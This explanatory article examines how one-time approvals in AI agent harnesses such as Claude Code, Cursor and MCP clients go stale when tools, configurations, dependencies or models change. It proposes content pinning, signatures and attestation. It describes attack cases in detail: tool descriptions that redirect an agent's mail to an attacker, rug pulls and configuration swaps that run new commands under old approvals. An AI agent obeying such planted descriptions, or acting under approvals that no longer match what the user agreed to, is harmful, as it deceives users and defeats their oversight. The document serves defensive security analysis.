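# When an approved component changes: one-time approval and continuous authorisation in AI agent systems

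## What is approved in an agent system, and what can change

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands, searching the web or sending messages, as well as writing text. Some of these actions can do harm, so agent products commonly ask a person before carrying them out and offer to remember the answer. The answer stays stored while the things it concerned continue to change. For example, a tool's publisher may release an update, a colleague may edit a shared file, or the company behind the model may replace it with a newer one.

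Whether the earlier approval should still count after such a change is a question of access control, the part of computer security that deals with who may do what. The question is older than AI, but it is more pressing with agents because much of what steers them is ordinary text, which many people can edit and which the model reads as instructions.

### The parts of an agent and who controls them

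A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it instructions, memory and tools, and carries out the actions the text specifies. Most of the examples here come from one harness, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, because Anthropic documents Claude Code's permission system in detail.

In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) say that a user authorises the model and its harness, including memory, tools and skills. They argue that monitoring only the model would miss changes to the mechanisms that select and carry out its actions. A "component" is any part that somebody can approve or change.

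| Component | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads instructions and results, chooses the next action | The company that supplies it; a user or administrator can also switch to another |
| Harness | Connects the model to instructions, memory and tools | The developer of the agent product, through updates |
| Tool | Performs one kind of action, such as sending a message | The harness developer for built-in tools, otherwise whoever runs the server that offers it |
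| MCP server | Offers tools from a separate program | Its publisher or, if it runs remotely, its operator |
| Skill | Holds reusable instructions, sometimes with code, for a type of task | Its author, or the agent itself where it can write skills |
| Memory | Keeps notes from one session to the next | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it reads |
| Project files | Hold the code, documents, instructions and settings of the working folder | Everyone who can write to the folder |

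The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the open standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by separate programs, called MCP servers. Each server supplies a list of tool definitions. According to the draft MCP specification, a definition contains a name, a description, the input format and, optionally, annotations about the tool's behaviour. The model reads the definition and can call the tool whenever it judges that the task requires it. The list may change, and a server that supports change notices should send one after each change. In an interactive session, Claude Code then fetches the new list without reconnecting, according to Anthropic's MCP guide.

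Servers can also reach a session by several routes. A user can add one privately, a team can share one through the project's `.mcp.json` file, a plugin can bring its own, and an organisation can supply one to all its staff. Reviewing the shared file therefore does not reveal every server that a session can load, as Anthropic warns in its security notes. Claude Code shows an approval prompt for servers from the shared file, but in non-interactive runs and some cloud sessions, where nobody can answer the prompt, it loads them without approval. Tabata (2026) notes more broadly in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that an MCP deployment seldom involves just one user and one application, and that its authorisation relationships may cross several organisations.

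### One approval, step by step

Suppose the model requests the command `npm test`, which runs a software project's tests. Claude Code looks for a rule that covers the command. If it finds none and the session is in Manual mode, it shows a prompt with the command and a short description. In the documentation's example, the prompt offers four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for `npm test *`; yes, and switch to auto mode; no. The asterisk stands for any further text.

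A plain yes allows one run. The second answer creates a grant, a stored record of the approval that the system consults later. Claude Code writes the grant as a rule in a settings file, normally at the root of the project's repository, and the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository.

The next time the model requests the command, Claude Code can run it without prompting the user. It checks the deny rules first, then the rules that force a prompt, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. For a shell command, it compares the text of the command with the text of the rule and does not consider what the project's tests contain at that point.

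The harness does all of this, and the model does not control it. Instructions in a prompt or a project file influence what the model tries to do, but they do not change the rules. Claude Code is the enforcement point here, meaning the component that allows or stops an action.

Many users will never see this prompt, because interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start by default in auto mode rather than manual mode. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it flags as unsafe. The user's own rules for denying actions or forcing a prompt still apply.

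The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves most of this to harness developers. Its general principles require host programs to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but also state that the protocol cannot enforce this. A tool's annotations can also affect whether an approval prompt appears. For example, a post on annotations from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes a client that automatically approves a tool marked read-only if it comes from a trusted server, and asks for confirmation if the tool is marked "destructive". Because the server supplies these annotations, the draft specification tells clients to distrust them unless they trust the server. This leaves open how the server came to be trusted and whether it still should be.

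### Trust, approval, authentication, authorisation

Trust is an expectation about how a component or its maker will behave, while approval is a decision to allow something. They usually go together, but a person may approve a single harmless action by a tool she does not trust, or trust a publisher whose software she has never installed. Software can store only the decision. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps a "trust setting" for each project in the same configuration file as the project's allowed tools. This setting records that someone once accepted a dialog. A directory listing is also weak evidence of how a component will behave. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its own directory against listing criteria, but it does not security-audit any MCP server.

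Authentication establishes who is acting, and authorisation determines what that party may do. When a user signs in to a remote mail server from Claude Code, the program receives a token that gives it access to her mailbox. Separate permission rules determine whether the agent may use the mail tool without asking her. The token and the permission are stored separately and can end at different times. When a user removes a remote server, Claude Code deletes its own copy of the token but does not revoke it at the service that issued it.

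Knowing who is calling does little by itself to establish what the caller is authorised to do. Since the July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (2026), every request carries the identity of the client program, which in the release post's example is a name and a version number. The draft specification makes a similar distinction for handles, the identifiers a server gives out so that later calls can refer to the same thing, such as a shopping basket. It describes a handle as a name and not a capability, and advises servers to check the caller's authorisation against it on every call.

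Zhang and Zhang distinguish between an agent's competence (what it can infer or plan), its affordances (the actions the harness makes available to it) and its authority (the effects the surrounding system will permit). This distinction helps with changes to the agent itself. A newer model may bring more competence and a new tool adds an affordance, but neither is by itself a reason to grant the agent more authority.

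### From one-time approval to continuous authorisation

A one-time approval stays in force until someone withdraws it, whatever changes in the meantime. Continuous authorisation is the opposite extreme, where the system uses current facts to decide again during use whether access should continue. This is the idea behind the "zero trust" approach to network security.

Most real arrangements fall in between. A grant can expire after a fixed time or at the end of a session, even if nothing has changed. It can lapse when the component changes, so that the person must approve the new version. The system can also check each action separately, by asking a person or by applying a rule to the current facts. Claude Code combines several of these methods. A saved command rule does not expire, permission to edit files lasts until the session ends, and a rule can force a prompt at every call.

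Zhang and Zhang compare such policies by which changes each one lets through. Full access for a session allows every change. Confirming each protected action catches many changes but requires the most prompts. A grant tied to the exact state of the agent lapses when a single byte differs, so it rejects many harmless changes. A grant tied to the list of tools lapses only when that list changes, so it allows all other changes, including a new set of instructions or a new stage of the task. Their paper is a formal argument without measurements, so it doesn't show how often these failures happen in practice.

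### The gap between check and use

The underlying weakness is the time-of-check to time-of-use gap, which programmers have known about for decades. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a program that checks the state of a resource before using it, but the state can change in between and invalidate the check.

The standard example is a program that runs with administrator rights on behalf of ordinary users. Before it writes to a file, it calls `access()` to check that the user may write there, then `fopen()` to open the file. Both functions take a file name. Between the two calls, an attacker replaces the file with a symbolic link, a pointer to some other file. `access()` correctly checked the original file, but because the name is the same, `fopen()` opens the link's target and the program writes to it with administrator rights.

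MITRE lists several remedies. The program can lock the resource before checking it, so that nothing can alter it until the work is done, or it can check and use the resource in one indivisible operation. If neither is possible, it can shorten the time between the check and the use, which makes an attack harder but does not remove the flaw. Claude Code guards against the file version of this problem by confirming, when a tool opens an approved file, that the path still leads to the location the permission check approved.

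In an agent system, data can change between one tool call and the next. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this problem in AgentDojo, an existing set of test tasks in banking, travel, chat and office work. They kept the 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls and do not themselves contain an attack. Checking the reference solutions by hand, they found 56 in which an early call reads something (a calendar, an inbox) and a later call relies on it being unchanged. No attacker took part, so these are opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks. In the chat environment, the average interval between the two calls was 1.7 seconds, and merging them into a single tool cut it to 0.07 seconds. Detecting the problem automatically was much harder, and a monitor that judged from tool descriptions alone caught at most a quarter of the vulnerable cases.

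There is still little research on this. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) puts only two papers in the category. The second found the same race condition in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent planning an action and clicking.

A stored approval lengthens the interval between decision and use from seconds to days or months. Zhang and Zhang call the reuse of a decision after the agent or its circumstances have changed a "temporal relative" of the classic gap. With a stored approval, the authorisation setting has changed, whereas in the classic case the protected resource has. The remedies for the classic gap have rough counterparts here. Fixing a tool to one exact version resembles a lock, an expiry date shortens the interval, and a check at each action brings the decision close to the use.

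### A mail tool, from Monday to Friday

An office manager connects an agent to her email through an MCP server named `mail`. Its `compose` tool can save a message as a draft or send it. She reads the tool's description, watches the agent draft two replies to customers, is satisfied with them, and allows the tool from then on. In Claude Code, this permission would be the rule `mcp__mail__compose`, which identifies the tool by the server's name and its own. She could not have used her settings file to limit the rule to drafts, because Claude Code skips any MCP rule in that file that has a condition in parentheses.

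By Friday one of five things has happened.

- **(a) The tool's description has changed.** The server may have announced it, and the harness may already have passed the new text to the model. The rule still matches, since the names are the same. The manager would have to go and look. (When the change is a harmful one, security researchers speak of a rug pull.)
- **(b) A library beneath the tool has changed.** The tool relies on other people's code, and one of those packages has a new version. The definition is the same to the letter, so a harness that compares definitions finds nothing. The server's operator may know about the update, or may have automated it.
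- **(c) The publisher has changed.** The original developer has sold the project. Name, description and code may all be identical on Friday, and the difference lies in who will write the next version. Buyer and seller know.
- **(d) The agent's model has been replaced.** Nothing about the tool is different, but another model now decides when to call it and what the messages contain. Zhang and Zhang would have someone measure the agent again before the grant continues, though they accept that a model upgrade can leave the possible effects exactly as they were.
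- **(e) Nothing has changed except the task.** The agent has moved from drafting replies to sending them. On Monday a poor result was a draft that the manager could delete, and on Friday it is in a customer's inbox. Zhang and Zhang include the step from draft to send in their list of changes that can make a grant stale, and regard changes of this type as the clearest case that monitoring of tools alone will miss.

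In all five cases, Friday's look-up finds Monday's rule, and the rule matches. In which cases does Monday's approval still count, and who would notice that this needs deciding?

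## What an approval is attached to: a name, a folder, the content or a publisher

The look-up succeeded on Friday because the office manager's rule consists of two names, the server's and the tool's, and both still exist. If Claude Code had stored the description she read on Monday, a rewritten description would not have matched and she would have seen a new prompt. A grant's binding is the thing it attaches to, and it determines which changes end the approval. The person who clicks "yes" usually cannot choose the binding.

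A grant bound to a name holds for whatever currently goes by that name. A grant bound to a folder holds for everything in one place on the disk, including files that arrive later. If the binding is to content, the grant holds for one exact text or program and lapses when any of it differs. If it is to a publisher, the grant holds for whatever that person or company issues, new versions included. (A grant can also cover a single action, as the plain yes did for one run of `npm test`.)

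The table applies the four bindings to the mail tool. In the folder case, the manager has trusted a shared office folder whose settings file lists the `mail` server. In the content case, the harness has stored the tool's definition.

| What differs on Friday | Name | Folder | Content | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The tool's description | Continues | Continues | Ends | Continues |
| (b) A library beneath the tool | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
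| (c) The publisher | Continues | Continues | Continues | Ends, if the buyer uses a new signing key |
| (d) The agent's model | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| (e) The task | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |

All four bindings concern the tool, so a change of model or task doesn't end any of them. A content grant would also end in case (b) if the harness could examine the server's whole program, but a harness connected to a remote server receives only the definition. It is sometimes right for an approval to continue after a change. A content grant, for example, ends even when the publisher has only corrected a spelling mistake.

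### Cursor and the server's name

The best-documented failure of attaching an approval to a name is in Cursor, an AI code editor. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), a report from the security company Check Point, examined what happened when somebody changed an MCP server's configuration after a user had approved it.

A project's configuration file lists its servers. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server on the user's computer, and arguments for that command. Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry and stored the approval under the entry's name. After that, it checked only the name and ran whatever command the entry contained. A colleague could therefore add a harmless entry to a shared project, wait for others to approve it, and then replace the command. The new command would then run with the user's rights every time they opened the project. Charikov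 and colleagues used this to gain lasting remote access to a test machine after a single approval.

An attacker first needed write permission on a branch the victim used, or the ability to write files on the victim's machine, according to MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10. In August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA attached an assessment that recorded no exploitation. Cursor treated the behaviour as a vulnerability. Its advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), describes attackers gaining persistent code execution by modifying an already trusted file.

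Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now prompts the user to accept or reject the changed entry before it takes effect. Version 1.3 therefore attaches approval to the entry's content instead of its name.

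At least for a time, Claude Code tied approval of a server to its name. In *MCP Config Swap*, Belt examined versions 2.1.34 and 2.1.63 and found that the first prompt displayed a server's command and arguments, but the settings file kept only its name. At later launches the program compared only names, after replacing every character other than a letter or digit with an underscore, so `mail-tool` and `mail_tool` would count as the same server. Anthropic closed Belt's report without treating it as a vulnerability. It based this on trust in the project folder, reasoning that anyone able to change a project's server file already has significant trust within that project.

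### Rug pulls and changed tool lists

In the Cursor case, a file on the user's machine changed. In a rug pull, the server starts sending a different tool description, and the file can stay the same. *MCP Security Notification* (2025), from the agent-security company Invariant Labs, described this risk and compared it to the one in package indexes such as PyPI, the public store of Python software, where an attacker can upload a package and add harmful code later. Elena Cross, quoted in Willison (2025), calls this "silent redefinition". Cursor's fix, as Check Point tested it, covers changes to the configuration entry, so it would not by itself catch a changed tool description.

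In an experiment directly relevant to the mail tool, Invariant connected Cursor to a trusted server that sends email and to a second server that offered a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained instructions about where to send emails. The agent then sent every message to the attacker's address, even when the user had named another recipient. It only had to read the description to be redirected and did not need to call the adding tool.

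The second server was malicious from the start in that experiment, but Invariant points out that a rug pull would let it pass the initial approval first. PolicyLayer, a security vendor, describes an Invariant demonstration of such a rug pull. A tool that offered a fact of the day had a harmless description at first launch. At the second launch, the server supplied a new description that made the agent forward the user's WhatsApp history through a separate, legitimate server. Both experiments were staged demonstrations rather than attacks on real users, but they show a limit of checking one tool at a time. The manager's `compose` tool could be unchanged while another tool's new description determines who receives her mail.

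The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, treats a changed tool list mainly as a matter of keeping copies up to date. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), change notices now go only to clients that have opened a subscription and asked for them. Model Context Protocol lists this new subscription among the major changes since the November 2025 version. The notice contains no description of what changed. Model Context Protocol's *Notifications* shows that, in the project's TypeScript toolkit, editing a tool's description produces the same message as adding a tool or switching one off.

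Servers must also state, in `ttlMs`, how many milliseconds a client may treat the list as fresh. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) is 300,000, or five minutes. Suppose the manager's harness fetches the list at 9:00 with that value, and the server's operator rewrites the description of `compose` at 9:02. If the harness has subscribed and the notice arrives, it should treat its copy as out of date immediately. Otherwise it can keep using the old description until 9:05, then fetch the new one when it next needs the list. If that fetch fails, it may keep using the old copy.

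The five-minute caching time is a hint that does not bind the server, so the server could make its change at 9:02. For the next three minutes, the model may be reading the old description while the server already behaves in the new way. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python toolkit sets the caching time to zero unless the developer chooses another value, so a client may fetch the list every time it needs it. A short caching time brings the new description to the model sooner but does not protect the user from a rug pull.

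The specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but it does not call for the harness to ask for consent again when the tool list or a tool's description changes. The fields it lists for a tool definition do not include a version number, hash or signature, so to detect a change, a harness has to compare each definition with its own saved copy.

The protocol is much stricter about signing in. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a server that passes a user on to another company's service to record consent separately for each client program. The server must also reject a request if its return address differs from the registered one by even a character. A browser cookie that stores the consent must identify the specific client, not just record that the user consented. A client must also register again when the service that issues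 its credentials changes. The protocol therefore requires exact binding for addresses and credentials, but not for the text that steers the model.

### The dispute over folders

A coding agent usually works in a repository, a project folder that several people can change and whose history is recorded. Besides the server list and the instructions for the model, the folder can hold hooks, commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments such as the start of a session. Because these files can start programs on the user's computer, the harness prompts her to say whether she trusts a folder when she first opens it, and stores her answer for that folder.

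In February 2026, the security company Mindgard told three vendors that a user's approval of a project remains in force after the project's configuration changes. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI all loaded the changed configuration under the old approval. The user only had to fetch her colleagues' latest changes and open the agent as usual. In Claude Code, Mindgard found nine routes for such changes besides the server list. In Codex, the project's file could also influence the sandbox, which limits what commands can reach, and the policy on when to ask for approval. Gemini CLI did show the project's servers in its first trust dialog, but it loaded later changes to them without showing another.

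All three companies closed the reports. Google's label was "Won't Fix – Intended Behavior".

*Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (August 2026), by the cybersecurity firm Immersive Labs, describes a case in which the attacker needs less access. The maintainer of an open-source project trusts her own repository. Months later a stranger submits a pull request, a proposed change that sits on a separate branch until she accepts it. She switches to the branch to review it and opens Claude Code. The program runs a command from the branch's server file before she types anything, even if she has not signed in.

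This does not fully match Belt's findings, since the server was new on that branch and Belt describes a prompt for names the user has not yet approved. Immersive Labs gives no version number, so the two accounts may concern different releases. Anthropic did not dispute the behaviour in its reply. The disagreement is over whether the earlier approval should cover it, and the vendors' case depends on three premises.

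Anthropic told Immersive Labs that trusting a repository also covers configuration and content "subsequently checked out into it, including other branches". It compared this with Workspace Trust in Microsoft's VS Code editor, where fetching new content does not bring back the trust prompt either.

Mindgard replies that the dialog does not explain this. The user sees the files as they are at that moment, with no warning that she is also accepting every future change by every future contributor. An approval she gave in January would cover changes by a contractor who joins in July, or by a thief who steals a colleague's access token in March. Immersive Labs accepts that Anthropic has described its own rules correctly, but objects that trusting a repository is a different decision from trusting every branch anyone proposes for it.

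The comparison with VS Code supports both sides. Workspace Trust works as Anthropic describes, but VS Code also requires users to confirm that they trust an MCP server after changing its configuration, according to Microsoft documentation that Mindgard quotes. VS Code therefore combines a lasting approval for the folder with a narrower check on the entries in dispute. Editors can also run tasks that a project defines, and Mindgard itself puts agents in the same group as such tasks. This makes Immersive Labs less convincing when it argues that opening an agent can execute a project's content, whereas opening a file in an editor cannot.

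The vendors' second premise is that code review is the proper safeguard. Anthropic told Mindgard that it expects users to rely on pull requests and review, as they do for the rest of their code. Mindgard answers that a reviewer can easily miss one changed word in a forty-file pull request, especially if she does not know that the word determines which program starts. This objection shows that review can fail, as any safeguard can.

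The Immersive Labs case is harder to answer. The maintainer opened the branch to review it, so the command ran before the safeguard could work. The argument about existing trust doesn't apply either, because a stranger who submits a pull request has no write access to the project. The maintainer could read the configuration before switching branches, as Immersive Labs recommends, but her safety would then depend on doing two ordinary steps in the right order.

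Finally, the vendors say that more prompts would tire users. OpenAI raised this with Mindgard, and added that people would face overlapping approvals if every developer tool asked separately about the same change. Mindgard calls the overlap a real coordination problem but thinks there would be few prompts in total, because server lists and hooks rarely change once a project is running. It guesses, without measurements, that most users would see no such prompt in an ordinary week. Immersive Labs concedes that some people would click straight through the prompts. The number of prompts would depend largely on which files trigger them. A team may edit its written instructions for the model far more often than its server list, and Mindgard's minimum proposal covers the server configuration and the scripts it refers to, but not the instruction files.

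The vendors' position is reasonable for a small team that reviews every change before anyone fetches it, but weak when somebody opens a branch in order to review it. The worry about tiring users doesn't justify never asking them, since they would rarely see a prompt if the check covered only files that start programs or alter permissions.

Some products have changed since February. Codex CLI 0.147.0 blocks the use of credentials in untrusted repositories (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*), but the dispute is about repositories the user has trusted. In March Anthropic fixed a fault that silently enabled every server in a project's shared file on first run (*Claude Code Changelog*, 2026). Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* mentions a trust prompt for a folder inside one the user already trusts, which suggests that approval of a parent folder does not always extend to everything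 below it. None of these changes makes a program ask again when a trusted folder's configuration changes. Anthropic defended the same position in its reply in the August article as it had to Mindgard in February.

### Binding to content

Mindgard, Immersive Labs and Belt all propose essentially the repair that Cursor adopted. It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text or file. The same text always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can construct a different text that has the hash of an existing one. Using a hash to fix a component to one exact version is called pinning.

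When the manager approves the mail tool `compose`, the harness would hash the tool's definition, including its description and input format, and store the hash with the grant. It would do the same for the configuration entry it uses to reach the server. It should also keep the approved text, since a hash can show that something changed but not what. A repository already keeps the old text of its files and records who changed them, but the manager has no such history for a remote server's tool list.

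At the start of the next session, and whenever it fetches a new list, the harness computes the hashes again. If they match the stored ones, the manager sees no prompt. If they differ, the harness holds back the changed component, shows her the old and new text side by side, and prompts her to approve the change. If she accepts, the new hash replaces the old one. If she refuses, the harness does not start the server or offer the tool to the model. If the server is remote, she may not be able to keep Monday's version, because the operator decides which version the server runs.

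The harness has to compare a tool's description with the approved version before the model reads the new text. Invariant Labs recommends checking the description's hash before executing the tool, but in its email experiment the harmful description worked without any call to the tool it belonged to. The harness therefore also needs to check the descriptions from every connected server, including those of tools that can't do damage themselves.

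How strict the comparison should be is partly a matter of taste. Cursor's fix prompts for approval again even if only a single space changes. A harness could ignore spacing and the order of fields, which would avoid some pointless prompts for configuration files. Ignoring small changes of wording in a description is much harder to justify, because the model reads the description as instructions and a single changed word may alter whom it writes to.

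Most of the mechanism is simple. According to Mindgard, Codex CLI already computes a fingerprint of the project's configuration but does not use it to end an old approval. An attacker with access to the user's computer could still get around the check by altering the stored hashes, as Immersive Labs acknowledges. More importantly, the hash covers only the content available to the harness. If a configuration entry makes the harness fetch a package from a public registry, the package's publisher can replace it without changing the entry. Belt and Immersive Labs both describe this weakness. Fixing it would require the entry to specify an exact version of the package and the harness to verify what it received.

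### Binding to a publisher

An approval attached to the content ends with every update, including security fixes. If it is attached to the publisher instead, it carries over to new versions from the same source, but the user then relies on the publisher to keep behaving well. In 2025, for example, a later release of the `postmark-mcp` mail package began copying users' messages to its developer.

To bind a grant to a publisher, the harness needs a reliable way to recognise the publisher. A name is not enough, because the MCP specification warns that the name a server gives for itself may not be unique and that clients should not use it to tell servers apart. The usual solution is a digital signature. The publisher signs a text with a private key it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text.

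Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) propose in *ETDI* (Enhanced Tool Definition Interface) that publishers sign the definitions of their MCP tools. Each definition carries a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs. The harness verifies the signature before showing the tool to the user, so an impostor cannot offer a tool under a well-known publisher's name without that publisher's key. When the user approves the tool, the harness records the version and permissions. In later sessions it verifies the signature again and compares the definition with its record. A changed definition without a valid signature fails verification, and if a new version is properly signed, the harness asks the user to approve it. ETDI can also use OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, so that an identity service vouches for the publisher and the tool's permissions.

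ETDI therefore uses the signature to tie the definition to a publisher, and the recorded version to tie the approval to particular content. In case (a) of the mail example, it would catch the new description even if the original publisher wrote and signed it. A scheme that checked only the signature would let that description through.

A valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed this text and that nobody has altered it since. The text may still be harmful, because a malicious publisher can sign a malicious description. The server may also behave differently from its definition, because the publisher can change the code behind `compose`, or a library it depends on, without changing the signed definition.

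The signature also identifies a key, not a person. If a thief copies the key, the thief's definitions pass the check until somebody reports the theft and harnesses stop accepting the key. If the mail tool's developer sells the project and hands over the key, the buyer's signatures look the same as the seller's. The manager's harness would detect the sale only if the buyer started using a new key or the service that certifies publishers recorded the change of owner.

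## Changes the approver cannot see

A harness must detect a change before it can prompt for approval again. It can compare only the text it holds with the approved version. The libraries that the mail tool depends on, the program on the operator's server and the model that writes the messages can all change while that text stays the same, and the office manager then sees no prompt.

### Dependencies beneath a fixed version

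Many configurations for software on the user's own computer don't specify a version, although this should be the easiest case because all the files are there to inspect. *Scanning the Harness* (2026), a survey of coding-agent configurations, found that 24.5% of the 1,063 setups with MCP configuration named a package without a version.

Pinning an MCP server to one version does not pin the packages it depends on, as the network-security company Corelight found in its own lab. An administrator's workstation ran the same release of an MCP server, with the same configuration, for five weeks. In that time the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, according to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*. Twenty-three of its 69 packages changed version, including the cryptography library, the library for JSON Web Tokens (a common format for login credentials)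 and the MCP software development kit. The workstation's servers reached 11 management systems, including the firewall, and connected to them over 1,600 times in one week. Any harmful code in a dependency would have had the same access.

The cause was the way the workstation's AI assistants started the servers. They used uvx, which fetches a Python package and starts it in a single step. A package declares which other packages it needs, often allowing a range of releases, such as any from 2.0 upwards. Its developers may also keep a lock file, which records the exact release and hash of each of those packages. For one community server, uvx followed the declared ranges and ignored the lock file. The configuration entry fixed the server's own release, but whenever uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it again chose releases from PyPI for the roughly 60 packages the server depended on.

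The assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts used a cached copy, but the cache held 19 builds of the same release, about one every couple of days. A hijacked package may be online for only minutes or hours, so each rebuild is another chance to install one. In June 2026, a worm on PyPI infected MCP-themed packages and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants.

Corelight did not report that any of the 23 changed packages was harmful, and one workstation cannot show how common the problem is. The company also reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of the 35, the recommended installation would pull dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or at each installation or image build. These servers were not a random sample either, but they show that the workstation's setup was ordinary.

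Independent evidence shows that the same version of a server can behave differently after it is reinstalled. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 published MCP servers at exact versions and repeated the same calls over eleven weeks. They had to reinstall four of the servers partway through, and three tools then gave different answers although every recorded version was the same. The tools' error messages came from a validation library, and the development kit the servers were built with accepted any release of that library across two major versions. A reworded error message does no damage, but a harmful change could get in the same way.

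Corelight then froze five servers. For each one, it pinned the source code to an exact state, installed the packages once from a lock file with hashes, started the program directly and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started the five servers 457 times, and each server's installed packages still matched the list from installation day.

A frozen server runs ageing code. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. James Lagermann, who ran the study, checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning if he finds one. Somebody has to keep checking and updating a frozen server in this way.

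Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that the security firm Glow Labs found coding agents installing old reference servers whose maintainers had archived the code in May 2025. One of these servers lets an agent operate a web browser. A flaw in it allows hidden instructions in text the agent reads to start any program on the computer, under an approval the developer gave for browsing. The maintainers will not fix it. Glow Labs knew of no attacks, but npm, the public store of JavaScript packages, had recorded more than 17.3 million downloads of the outdated packages since July 2025. A hash comparison would not prompt the developer to approve the server again, because the code has not changed.

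A harness could record the full list of installed packages and request approval again whenever the list changes. On Corelight's workstation, it would have done so every two or three days, about libraries most users have never heard of. Freezing package versions is better if someone competent maintains the lock file, because that person can decide when to update and see what the update contains.

### Servers that run elsewhere

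A user can freeze only the code she has a copy of. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 census that counted 332,130 MCP servers that run only remotely and 151,497 packages that run only on the user's machine. The counts come from public traces such as registries and certificate logs, so they don't measure use. Some local packages also depend on a remote service. The study found 49 packages whose operators placed advertising in the results, and in 22 of them the paid links came from the operator's own backend. The operator could change those links without changing the package's hash.

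For a remote server, the harness can still check whether the server's address and tool definitions have changed. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry that had published more than one version. In 40.6% of them, the description or destination had changed while the identifiers stayed the same, and 370 had moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the harness can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. A harness that stored the old address could at least show the manager that the address has changed.

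The 40.6% includes many rewritten descriptions and leaves out servers with a single version. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed all the servers in the registry and found that only 3.3% changed their description within 30 days. Both studies cover short catalogue entries. The registry does not store tool definitions, so neither study shows how often those change.

A changed definition can give a tool new powers without breaking existing calls. For example, an operator could add an optional field for hidden recipients to `compose`. *SchemaCaps* (2026) looked for such updates in successive releases of official and popular locally run servers. Among 580 changes that kept old calls valid, it found at least 76 that widened what the tool could do, concentrated in six servers. A harness that tested only whether old calls still worked would miss these changes.

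If a tool's definition is unchanged, only the server's behaviour can show that something else has changed. Chen and colleagues' method records a tool's answers to a set of test calls when someone first approves it. Later, the harness repeats a random sample of those calls, removes details that always vary, such as timestamps, and scores each answer from 0 (same as the stored one) to 1 (completely different). If the average score exceeds a limit, the harness refuses the tool. In 16 agent tasks where a tool with a copied description returned wrong data, this check cut the number of affected tasks from 15 to 9.

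The results from real servers were harder to interpret, because comparing answers cannot show whether the program changed or only the information it reports. Over the eleven weeks, 7 of 59 tools gave different answers although their version numbers stayed the same. Three were the ones that changed after reinstallation, and three belonged to a weather server, whose answers should change. The seventh recommended pages from Amazon's technical documentation. Its score rose from 0.10 after one day to 1.00 after 55 days. Chen and colleagues traced the rise to the documentation service behind the tool but did not find the exact cause.

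Test calls can also miss a change altogether. If a tool gives wrong answers on 1% of inputs, it will pass 32 random test calls about 72% of the time (0.99^32), even if one wrong answer is enough for refusal. More calls won't reveal side effects that never appear in an answer. A tool such as `postmark-mcp` can copy users' mail to its developer while returning the usual confirmation. Testing `compose` is also awkward because each call saves or sends a message. Chen and colleagues recommend using a separate copy of the server that the tester can reset, but the manager would need the operator to provide one.

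*MCPShield* (2026) proposes a wider set of signals, including the number of tools, contact with new internet domains, writes to files and shifts in output. A language model weighs these signals across repeated calls and is told that a change alone is not malicious. However, a harness can monitor a program's files and connections only if it supervises the running program, so it would see few of these signals from a remote server.

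Remote attestation would give the user better evidence about the code the server runs. The operator runs the server in a protected area of a processor. The processor computes a hash of the loaded program and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The harness verifies the signature and compares the hash with the one the manager approved, which extends pinning to a machine she does not own.

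Attestation requires the operator to have suitable hardware and to cooperate. Somebody must also be able to inspect the program and reproduce its hash, because otherwise the hash only identifies unknown code. Attestation would have to cover every machine that might answer a request. TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI* reports that, since the July 2026 release of MCP, any instance of a server behind a load balancer, which distributes requests among machines, can handle a request. The signed hash describes only the program, so attestation would not cover data that the program later fetches from a database or another company's service.

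### One model name, several models

Most agents reach their model through an API, an interface where a program sends text to a named model and receives its answer. The provider can keep the same name while changing the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's answers. It can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each request. It can compress the model by storing the weights less precisely (quantization), or route requests to different machines or to a different model. The harness still sends the same name, and everything in its settings and the user's grants still matches.

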